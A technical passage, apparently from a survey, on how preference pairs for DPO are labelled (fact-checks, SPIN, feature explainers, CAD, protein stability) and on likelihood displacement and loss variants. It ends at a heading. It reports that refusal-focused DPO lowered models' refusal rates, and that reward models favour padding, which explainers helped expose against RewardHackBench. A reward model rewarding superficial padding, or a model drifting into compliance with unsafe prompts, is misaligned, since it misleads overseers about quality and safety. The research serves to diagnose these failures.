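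It is also doubtful that v measures hallucination, because it comes from the chosen response and contains no information about whether the rejected response is invented. In the algorithm printed in the earlier version, the model processes the same chosen text five times, so the probabilities can differ only through randomness in training, such as dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. Without that randomness, v is 0 and the arbitrary constant ε sets the scale of the loss.

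### Higher scores, measured against the same sources

On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO scored 28.73 on ROUGE-L and the full method scored 31.22. DPO with the easy-to-hard ordering scored 30.00, so the 28.73 baseline apparently lacked the ordering. If so, the new loss accounts for about half of the gain.

The earlier version of the paper, which has lower scores overall, tested the two additions separately. DPO scored 24.17. Adding Actuality alone raised this to 24.79, adding Finesse alone raised it to 24.43, and adding both raised it to 25.72. But the Actuality weights nearly double the emphasis on the chosen response, which could bring the model's wording closer to the fact-checkers' even if the scores behind the weights were meaningless. Giving every pair the same two weights, such as 1.9 and 0.6, would show whether those scores contribute anything.

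A model also scores higher on ROUGE-L when its explanations resemble the sources of the training data, because the test explanations come from the same sites. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the test explanations for real stories with the same prompt it used for the training data, so a model can raise its score on those stories by repeating that the news is true.

The human evaluation is better evidence, since people can recognise a good explanation in different words. Three students with experience in verifying news rated the explanations without knowing which model had written them. They rated four dimensions, including agreement with the fact-checkers' justification, completeness and clarity. The average rating rose from 3.87 to 4.23. But the students could still be influenced by a model's style, and the average can rise because explanations are fuller or clearer, even if they are no more accurate.

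### What else differs between the two texts?

The chosen and rejected responses differ in much more than accuracy. For fake stories, journalists wrote the chosen response and a model wrote the rejected one. The journalists' explanations are detailed and firmly worded, while the prompt for the rejected responses asked for a single paragraph. The model being trained can widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses by learning any of these differences. Hin-DPO makes this more likely because it pushes hardest against rejected responses that are accurate, and two accurate explanations differ mainly in style and detail.

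The two writers also had different information. The fact-checkers could find the full speech and see where the clip had been cut, but nobody could learn this from the first paragraph. (A table in the paper lists the models' input as the full article, but the description of the dataset specifies the first paragraph, and the three answers about the Gandhi clip fit that better.)

If a model sees only the first paragraph, training it to prefer the fact-checkers' explanation may therefore teach it to describe evidence it has never seen. For example, it could learn that fake-news explanations often mention an edited video, and claim that a video was edited whenever a story sounds suspicious. *FLAME* found a similar effect with biographies, where accuracy fell sharply when a model was trained to prefer responses written with retrieved documents over those written without them.

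For real stories, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the chosen response and one of the three rejected ones, but it had the site's text and an instruction to insist that the news was true only when writing the chosen one. The phrase "This news is completely true" then makes the chosen response easy to recognise without adding any evidence.

### SPIN: always preferring the dataset's text

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies the same labelling rule to any dataset of example answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model already trained on such a dataset. The model answers the dataset's prompts again, and each pair uses the dataset answer as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs with the DPO loss produces a new model, which generates the rejected responses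 for the next round and serves as the reference model.

The goal is imitation. For an ideal model with unlimited data, Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that each round changes the probability of a response as follows, before rescaling:

new probability = old probability × (dataset probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

Here λ has the same role as β. Suppose an answer has a probability of 40% in the dataset and 10% under the model, a ratio of 4. Setting λ = 2 means multiplying the model's probability by the square root of that ratio, which is 2, so the probability rises to 20%. When the model matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 and training stops. The formula applies equally to true and false answers, so a mistake that is common in the dataset will become common in the model.

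Imitation can still improve accuracy if the dataset is good. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the initial model gave invented percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer that it had no current data. After one round of training, the model gave a similar disclaimer and no percentages.

Over several rounds using 50,000 prompts, SPIN also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. After the first round, the model already scored about the same as one trained using DPO on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged. Chen, Deng and colleagues call the dataset's answers human, but OpenAI's models had generated the dialogues, so in this experiment SPIN mostly taught a weaker model to imitate stronger ones.

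Later experiments found smaller and less stable gains. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of SPIN on the same starting model and tested it on a different set of ten benchmarks. The average rose from 38.56% to 41.14% by the third round, then slipped to 40.62% by the fifth. On Mistral-7B, *SPACE* (2025) reports a rise from 48.42% to 49.33%, then a fall to 48.57%.

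Both papers attribute the decline to the shrinking difference between the model's answers and the dataset's. If the two answers to a prompt are identical, the margin is always zero and the loss gives no guidance. But similar distributions can still produce different individual answers, and then the original proof implies that the current model is the best solution. With a limited dataset, training may instead learn accidental differences between individual answers, which could also explain the decline.

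Wang and colleagues also found that in nearly half of the examples they examined, a higher log-ratio coincided with a lower probability. SPIN can thus raise the probability of the dataset's answer while still leaving the model more likely to write its own version. Their alternative drops the reference model, adds a comparison between the model's current answers and its original ones, and reached 43.47% after five rounds. *SPACE* instead evaluates the dataset's answer and the model's answer separately, and reached 52.43%.

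### When both responses come from a teacher

*LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that helps teachers write multiple-choice maths questions. The model is given a question and a description of a student's error, and the correct response is the wrong answer that a student making that error would reach.

For example, the question might ask for 130% of 40, which is 52. A student who finds 13% instead would answer 5.2, and one who adds the two numbers would answer 170. If the prompt describes the first error, 5.2 is the chosen response and 170 is the rejected one. If it describes the second, the labels are reversed.

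The dataset has 1,434 questions, each with three wrong answers and a teacher's description of the error behind each answer. For each description, the matching answer is chosen over each of the other two, which gives six pairs per question. Every answer is chosen in two pairs and rejected in two, so neither its author nor its style predicts the label, and the model has to use the description of the error.

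After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave the teacher's exact answer 44.8% of the time. Adding DPO on these pairs raised this to 51.4%. Some of the gain came from alternating between DPO and further supervised training, since DPO alone reached 47.7%.

Parikh and colleagues also developed LookAlike, which takes the rejected responses from the model's own output. An answer that exactly matches the teacher's is treated as chosen, and any other as rejected. LookAlike scored 51.6%, almost the same as the pairs made entirely from teachers' answers. The team presents the method as needing no ground-truth labels, but it needs the teacher's answer for the comparison.

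Exact matching works for a number such as 5.2, but the team also used it in the reverse task, where the model sees a wrong answer and describes the error behind it. A correct description in different words then becomes a rejected response, and the pair trains the model to copy the teacher's wording. Accuracy on this task, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, was 57.2% with LookAlike and 57.0% with the teacher-only pairs, so the flawed labels did not visibly reduce accuracy. In a separate test on 40 questions, two people with teaching experience gave LookAlike's descriptions an average rating of 0.59, compared with 0.40 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.81 for the teachers' own.

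### How to separate truth from style

The same arrangement would suit the Hindi data. Suppose fact-checkers have explained two misleading clips of the same politician. Each explanation can be the chosen response for its own clip and the rejected response for the other. Fact-checkers wrote both in a similar style, but only one is true of the clip in the prompt.

A developer can also test a model that has already trained on the original pairs. The test needs four explanations of the same story, with a true and a false reason each written in both styles. For the Gandhi clip, the false reason might be that AI generated it. Suppose the log-ratios came out as follows:

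| | Fact-checker's style | Model's style |
|---|---|---|
| True reason | +4 | −1 |
| False reason | +3 | −2 |

Changing the style moves the log-ratio by 5, and changing the reason moves it by only 1. Training would have raised the probability of a false explanation in the fact-checkers' style and lowered that of a true one in the model's style. If training had mainly taught the model to prefer true explanations, changing the reason would move the log-ratio more than changing the style.

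A developer could train on truth more directly by copying the fact-checkers' explanation and changing only the reason, keeping the length and tone the same. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a related method that adds falsified responses to the training data and labels each response as factual or not. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. The method reduces to standard DPO when both responses have the same factual label, whereas Hin-DPO changes the weights even when both are accurate.

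Falsified copies wouldn't give the model the information the fact-checker had. If the prompt contains only the first paragraph, the model still can't tell whether someone cut the clip or generated it with AI. The prompt would also need to include the evidence, such as a transcript of the full speech, so the model could learn to base its explanation on it.

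## How can a known model or simulator label the pairs?

An explanation of how a computer model behaves is easier to check than a fact-checker's account of how someone cut a video clip, which most readers have to trust. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it. For example, if the explanation is that the model gives higher scores to longer answers, a developer can lengthen an answer and see whether its score rises.

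The model supplies the ground truth, even if it is a bad one. If a reward model favours long-winded answers, its scores are a poor measure of quality but still show correctly which answers it favours. Design software and laboratory instruments can label pairs in a similar way. As with unit tests for code, the label holds only for the inputs tested.

### Descriptions of features inside a language model

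As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large set (16,384 in one case). Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as a programming language, and its activation (a single number) is high when the text involves that concept. The features come without names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

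He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to write these descriptions. The explainer receives the feature as a vector, which they add to its internal state at a placeholder in the prompt. Its supervised training used descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website about such features, where GPT-4o-mini had written them. The team then built pairs from features that the explainer had not seen:

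1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions of a feature.

2. Another language model writes four short texts to match each description.

3. The target model, which contains the feature, processes the texts. The highest activation in any of the four is the description's score.

4. The description with the highest score becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the best of those that score at least 15% lower.

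Suppose the six descriptions score 40, 36, 33, 20, 5 and 0. The chosen description is the one that scored 40, and the rejected one is the one that scored 33. The description that scored 36 is too close to the best to be the rejected one, since its score is only 10% lower. Rejecting the 33 gives the explainer a harder comparison than rejecting the 0 would. If all six scores are low or nearly equal, the feature yields no pair.

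After one round of DPO, the new explainer wrote new candidate descriptions, mostly for the same features, and the team ran a second round. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write ten new sentences from each description and calculated the share that pushed the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round raised generative accuracy by 26% over supervised training alone, and the second raised it to 58.4%. The Neuronpedia descriptions that the explainer was first trained to imitate scored 33.9%, and descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%.

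This test closely resembles the training label, since both reward descriptions that a language model can use to write activating text. The output score, which is more independent, comes from amplifying the feature inside the target model and having an AI judge pick which of three sets of generated texts fits the description. The first round of DPO raised this score by only 5 points.

The label shows that a description can activate the feature at least once in four attempts, but not that it covers everything the feature responds to. If a feature responds to code in any language, "Python code" can score as high as "code". He, Zhao and colleagues found signs of this problem when they increased the number of candidates from two to ten. Generative accuracy rose but the output score fell, probably because choosing the highest activation favours narrow descriptions.

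A description can also contain details that nobody has tested. One feature's description specified film titles containing the word "Hates". A text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest on record for that feature. The researchers conclude that the description identifies the exact trigger, but the word might have the same effect outside a film title. Testing a few ordinary sentences that contain "Hates" would show whether it does.

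### Reasons for a reward model's score

A reward model normally gives a response a score without any reasons. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to supply them. The explainer sees a prompt and two responses, and lists differences that may have earned one of them the higher score, such as a direct answer or a numbered list. It first trained on reasons that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 examples. The preference pairs came from another 4,000:

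1. The explainer writes four lists of reasons for each example, and the team removes duplicates.

2. For each reason, GPT-5.4 mini makes two small edits. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.

3. The reward model scores both edited responses. A reason passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

4. The reasons that pass form the chosen response, and an equal number of reasons that failed form the rejected response.

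The team ran one round of DPO. The table shows the share of reasons that passed both edits on new examples, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer, supervised training only | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% of reasons would pass by chance. DPO clearly helped, but more than half of the reasons still failed. Some of the others may have passed by chance, because any change in the right direction counts, however small.

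Editing a response is an experiment, so it gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation between a behaviour and a score. But an edit can change more than the intended behaviour. One prompt was a question about why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response was muddled, attributing "wings or the ability to fly" to cattle before denying that they could fly naturally. The proposed reason for the difference in scores was that the better response answered directly before adding context. To add this behaviour, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scoring response, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The score may have risen more because the answer was clear and correct than because it came first.

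The removal edit was a better test because it kept the correct answer but moved it after the explanation. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8, so position seems to matter, though probably less than the first edit suggests. AI judges gave edits made this way an average of more than 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended behaviour, so the judges may be missing side effects of this kind.

He, Wu and colleagues used the reasons to improve the reward model. They looked for reasons that passed both edits in cases where the model disagreed with people, and found habits such as favouring padding and polished language. They then had GPT-4o add these features to rejected responses and trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it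 to 76.2%, so the targeting accounts for only part of the gain.

### Explanations that reveal a classifier's answer

An explanation can also be judged by whether it lets someone else work out what the model decided. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image classifiers. Each explanation is a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, such as "yellow belly (yes)" for a photo of a bird. One network, the speaker, selects the claims using the classifier's internal representation of the image. A second network, the listener, predicts the classifier's label from the claims alone.

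In each round, the speaker produces four explanations of an image. Ranking them gives six pairs for DPO, and the ranking depends on two things:

score = fidelity + α · log(the listener's probability for the classifier's label)

Fidelity is the share of claims that match the image's annotations, except that a correct "no" counts 0.4 times as much as a correct "yes". The team set α to 0.2. After the speaker's DPO update, the listener trains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

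Suppose one explanation has six correct "yes" claims, but the listener assigns the classifier's label a probability of 2%. Its score is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22. Another explanation has five correct claims and one false one, and the listener assigns the label 95%. Its score is 0.83 − 0.01 = 0.82, so the explanation with the false claim is preferred.

The baseline is a speaker trained for fidelity alone, because both networks start from random weights and an untrained speaker would be a meaningless comparison. On photos of 200 bird species, the listener recovered the classifier's label 13.5% of the time with the baseline speaker and 52.8% with the full method. On 300 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the rate rose from 33.7% to 67.1%.

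Claims that help the listener network do not always help people. In a study, 40 participants each chose among five bird species after reading only the claims. For the American goldfinch, the listener network was right 100% of the time and people were right 52% of the time. The explanation left out the goldfinch's black wings and mentioned its yellow belly, which Wilson's warbler, another of the five species, also has.

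Teneggi and colleagues also trained a speaker for a simulated listener that preferred claims about the head, colours and patterns. The speaker's explanation for the goldfinch included the black wings, and people's accuracy on that bird rose to 79%. But their accuracy on Wilson's warbler fell from 60% to 36%, apparently because the new explanation no longer described the bill.

None of these results shows why the classifier chose its label. A yellow belly may be visible in the photo and point to the right species even if the classifier relied on the leaves in the background. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that the speaker can use claims that played no part in the classifier's decision. Changing the colour of the belly and running the classifier again would test more directly whether the belly affected the label.

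People annotated the bird photos used for the fidelity score, but another model annotated the ImageNet photos, so fidelity on ImageNet measures agreement with that model, which can be wrong. *Preference Optimization for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studied classifiers that base their decisions on annotated concepts, and found that wrong annotations reduced performance by 25% in some cases. It proposes a loss based on DPO that limits this drop.

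### Engineering drawings

Computer-aided design (CAD) software builds a part from a sequence of commands, such as drawing a closed outline and extending it into a solid. If the outline has a gap, the commands do not compile and the software produces no part.

In *CADCrafter*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn photographs into these commands. They sampled designs, ran them through the compiler and built 10,000 pairs, each with one design that compiled and one that did not. Their diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, and the exact probability of its output is hard to calculate. The loss therefore replaces each log-ratio with a measure of how much more accurately the policy removes noise from the design than the reference model does.

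One stage of DPO on these pairs cut the share of designs that failed to compile from 8.1% to 4.2% when the model was given a single image of each object. A plain cube compiles no matter what the photograph shows, so training on these labels could have led the model to draw simple shapes. This doesn't seem to have happened, because the median distance between the generated and true shapes also fell, from 0.072 to 0.049. Checking this required a comparison with the true designs, since the compiler doesn't use the photograph.

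A graded score can carry more information than a pass or a fail. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that adds constraints to flat sketches, such as making two lines parallel or fixing the length of an edge. A curve is fully constrained when its size and position are fixed. The model generated eight sets of constraints for each sketch, and a commercial solver applied them. In each pair, the chosen set fully constrained a larger share of the curves than the rejected set, so a set that fully constrained nine curves out of ten would be preferred to one that fully constrained six.

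The table compares two rounds of DPO with other training methods. A sketch is unsolvable if its constraints conflict, and stable if applying them leaves its parts roughly where they were.

| Training | Fully constrained | Unsolvable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good sketches | 34.2% | 3.9% | 92.5% |
| DPO, two rounds | 64.9% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
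| Supervised training on the model's own successful samples | 71.7% | 7.7% | 85.5% |
| RLOO (reinforcement learning) | 93.1% | 1.3% | 89.2% |

DPO nearly doubled the share of fully constrained sketches, but it also doubled the share of unsolvable ones. The ranking rewarded constrained curves, whereas RLOO's reward also penalized conflicts and distortion. Casey and colleagues attribute RLOO's lead to its use of fresh samples throughout training. The fourth row somewhat supports this explanation, because the method there discarded unsolvable samples and still did no better than DPO on this measure. RLOO's richer reward probably helped too.

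Even a fully constrained sketch may not be what the designer wants. Suppose a plate has a hole in its centre. Fixing the hole 20 mm from the left edge stops it from moving sideways, but if the designer later widens the plate, the hole will be off-centre. Constraining the hole to stay midway between the left and right edges would keep it centred. The score is the same for either constraint, and Casey and colleagues describe full constraint as only a first step towards capturing a designer's intent.

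### Protein stability

In biology, laboratory measurements can label the pairs. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* describes a model that takes a protein's structure as the prompt and generates an amino acid sequence as the response. Measured stability determines which sequence is better. One version trains on pairs, another on longer rankings, and a third on the measured values themselves, which also show how much the sequences differ.

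A laboratory has to make a protein before measuring it, which is slow if every training round needs new samples. *ProteinZero* (2025) includes a DPO baseline that relies on predictions instead. The model generates eight sequences for each structure, and a reward model determines the pairs. Training uses a structure only if at least half of its sequences score above 80 on pLDDT, which measures a structure-prediction program's confidence in its result. Prediction is quick enough to repeat every round, but a sequence can become the chosen response because the reward model is wrong about it. Measured labels avoid that error but cover only the measured property, so a very stable protein may still not function.

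## Why can training on correct pairs make the correct answer less likely?

Even when a pair is labeled correctly, DPO training can make the chosen response less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even if both become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

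Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the chosen response's log-ratio to −4 and the rejected response's to −14. The margin is 10 and the scaled margin is 1, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. But the chosen response is about 55 times less probable than before training. Log-ratios of +1 and −9 would have given the same loss.

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss function doesn't control which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

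When training makes the preferred response less likely, other responses become more likely. This matters less if the prompt asks for a poem, because many other poems would also be acceptable. The correct solution to a maths problem can be worded in many ways, so some of the lost probability may go to another correct solution, but there are far more possible wrong ones.

The probability may also go to a mistake the model already tends to make. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment with DPO on the question "11 × 12 = ?". The correct answer became more probable and the rejected answer less probable, as intended. But another unwanted answer, which had been likely from the start, also became more probable.

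Pang and colleagues labeled their pairs with an answer key, but ordinary DPO still reduced their model's accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions first raised accuracy on MATH from 12.5% to 16.8%, and DPO on the pairs then lowered it to 10.5%.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Researchers had attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets or the supervised training before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen without any of these. They asked small models to answer, in a single token, whether they agreed with a statement. Each DPO run then used one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

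| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 99% → 3% | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |

In the first row, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. In the other three, where the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. The team found similar results in models trained without the supervised stage.

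The cause is how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Each token in its vocabulary has a list of the same length, called an unembedding. To get a token's score, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, including those outside the pair.

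Suppose each list has just one entry: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", training moves the hidden embedding in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A step of size 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and the score of "Never" by 2, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 68% | 24% |
| Never | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
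| Yes | 5% | 29% | 76% |

"No" starts out 8.5 times as probable as "Never" and ends up about 63 times as probable, so the loss falls at every step even though the model has switched to "Yes". Real embeddings have thousands of entries, but the same thing can happen when the embeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens point in similar directions.

### Measuring similarity with CHES

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden embeddings over all the positions in the chosen response to get C, and do the same for the rejected response to get R. Then

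CHES = C · R − C · C

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If C is (3, 1) and R is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If R is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

To test this, the team sorted two general preference datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the higher a group's CHES score, the more severe the displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses much less probable, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more probable. Edit distance, which measures how many changes would turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

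The score depends partly on length. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive dot products, so a long rejected response makes C · R large. A second version of the score uses averages instead of sums to remove this effect.

### Training a model to refuse made it comply

The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one.

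The only goal of training on these pairs was to make the model refuse, but DPO cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the preferred and rejected responses were similar, as in the experiment with "No" and "Never".

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores fixed the problem, and the refusal rate rose. Adding an NLL term to the loss also prevented the drop, but the refusal rate rose less than it did with filtering. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when the team kept more.

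Pairs from a pass-or-fail checker avoid the worst of this because they never contain two correct answers. A filter that discards 85% of the data is also wasteful when correct samples are scarce. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Its method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. It then combines the results into an update, without running DPO on the similar pairs.

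### Wrong answers that are almost right

A correct and an incorrect solution can share most of their reasoning. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied this in GRPO, which also makes wrong responses less probable. They sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, applied a single update and measured how the probability of the correct solutions changed. It barely rose for some problems and fell for others.

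The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong solutions were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong solution had the right list of primes and the right method, counting the odd ones, but it left out 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. Penalising the whole solution also penalises its correct steps, which are much the same as those in the correct solution.

Ignoring the wrong solutions altogether made the correct ones more probable for most problems, but average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on tokens in the wrong solutions where it most lowered the probability of the correct ones. Average accuracy rose to 41.9%, though most of the gain over ordinary GRPO came from solving one more problem in a 30-problem competition. In four other comparisons, the method gained 0.9 to 2.4 points.

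### Changing the loss

A developer can also keep the pairs and change the loss. Pang and colleagues added an NLL term, averaged over the tokens of the chosen response:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(chosen) / (number of tokens in the chosen response)

With α set to 1, the added NLL term pushes up the chosen log-probability of a 200-token solution with a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's own push starts with a weight of 0.05 when β is 0.1, but weakens as the margin widens, reaching 0.005 at a margin of about 29. The NLL term's push stays the same, so its relative effect grows with the margin.

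Adding the term raised GSM8K accuracy from 61.8% to 73.1% in the first round. The margin between chosen and rejected solutions widened with or without the term, but the chosen solutions became more probable only with it.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · [ margin − λ · max(0, −chosen log-ratio) ] )

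*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number f slightly below 1, which weakens the push against the rejected response. The table compares the losses at two points with the same margin, assuming λ = 5, f = 0.75 and a chosen response of 200 tokens. For the NLL term, it includes only the change since the start of training.

| Loss | Log-ratios −4 and −14 | Log-ratios +1 and −9 |
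|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO with the NLL term | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| DPO-Positive | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.42 | 0.38 |

DPO-Positive makes the sharpest distinction. Its loss of 1.31 is well above the starting 0.69, so training would move away from that point. But if the rejected log-ratio fell to −34, the larger margin would cancel the penalty and the loss would be 0.31 again. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also argues that DPO-Positive shares DPO's problem.

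On a test set from UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues calculated that for 71.4% of pairs, an update that makes the rejected response less probable also makes the chosen one less probable. DPO-Shift weakens that update, which protects the chosen response but usually narrows the margin, so they recommend an f close to 1. In some of their pairs the responses barely differed, and in one both were the single word "Female." A checker would have scored these the same and discarded the pair.

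### SquaredPO

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the KL penalty meant to keep the policy close to the reference model. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset.

Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty for that response is proportional to t · log t, which is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. With the weaker penalty and some mild assumptions, the best policy gives every response in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 37% of its probability under the reference model.

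Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses the penalty (log t)² / 2, which is lowest when t is 1. In the loss, this divides each log-ratio by its t:

loss = −log σ( β · [ chosen log-ratio / chosen t − rejected log-ratio / rejected t ] )

At a log-ratio of −4, t is about 0.018, so the chosen log-ratio has 55 times the weight it has in DPO, and a further fall raises the loss sharply.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts with either DPO or SquaredPO, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass through the data to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's was 50.8% after one and 51.0% after four. SquaredPO prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model. It still made the chosen summaries less probable, though by less than DPO did.

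The formula's chosen term is largest when t is e, so once a correct solution is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, making it more probable increases the loss. This is a drawback for checked answers, because the correct solution to a hard problem may need to become far more probable than that. Pipano and colleagues did not test their loss on problems with checkable answers.

### When the NLL term lowers accuracy

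*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result with the NLL term. The model solves maths problems by writing Python code and reading the output, for up to six rounds. A script checks the final answer.

Multi-turn DPO leaves the Python output out of the log-ratios because the interpreter, not the model, produced it. The derivation of DPO still holds, since the same code always gives the same output. After three rounds of multi-turn DPO, Gemma-1.1-it-7B scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 81.7% for DPO on the whole text, including the Python output.

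They then tried adding the NLL term, both to this model and to a copy that had received only 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | None | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| | Multi-turn DPO, three rounds | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| | With the NLL term | 81.7% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuned for 100 steps | None | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| | Multi-turn DPO, one round | 57.8% | 27.9% |
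| | With the NLL term | 61.0% | 30.1% |

The NLL term made the chosen solutions more probable in the fully fine-tuned model. Partway through the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. The model trained without the term was still more accurate, so some displacement is evidently harmless even in maths. A wider margin between chosen and rejected solutions may matter more, or the probability may have moved to other correct solutions.

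Xiong and colleagues suggest that the term helps when the starting model is underfitted, meaning it has not yet learned enough from examples of the task. Pang and colleagues started from a general chat model, which fits this explanation. In a well-trained model, the term may instead concentrate probability on a few familiar solutions and leave less variety for later rounds.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Pang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning first. DPO from the fine-tuned model scored 60.3% on GSM8K, and adding the NLL term raised this to 73.1%, the same as without the fine-tuning. But their fine-tuning used only solutions to the 7,500 training problems, while Xiong and colleagues used 510,000 examples.

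The size and number of the updates may matter too. Xiong and colleagues found that ordinary DPO ruined their model within a few steps at a learning rate of 1e-6, but improved it at 2e-7 or 4e-7. Their best models usually appeared within 600 steps. Pang and colleagues trained a much larger model at 7e-7 for up to 5,000 steps.

The two papers also got their responses from different sources. Xiong and colleagues sampled all of theirs from recent versions of the model, while Pang and colleagues added a human-written solution to each GSM8K problem's correct pool. On ARC, which had no such solutions, the NLL term added only 2 points. The term also helped on MATH, which did have written solutions, so it is hard to separate the effect of these solutions from the difficulty of the task.

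The simplest explanation that fits both papers is that the NLL term helps when the model still has a lot to learn from the chosen solutions, or when large updates would otherwise lower their probability too much. If the model has already been fine-tuned thoroughly and the updates are small, the term may do more harm than good. A proper test would vary the amount of fine-tuning and the learning rate separately on the same model.

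### Can two responses be too similar?

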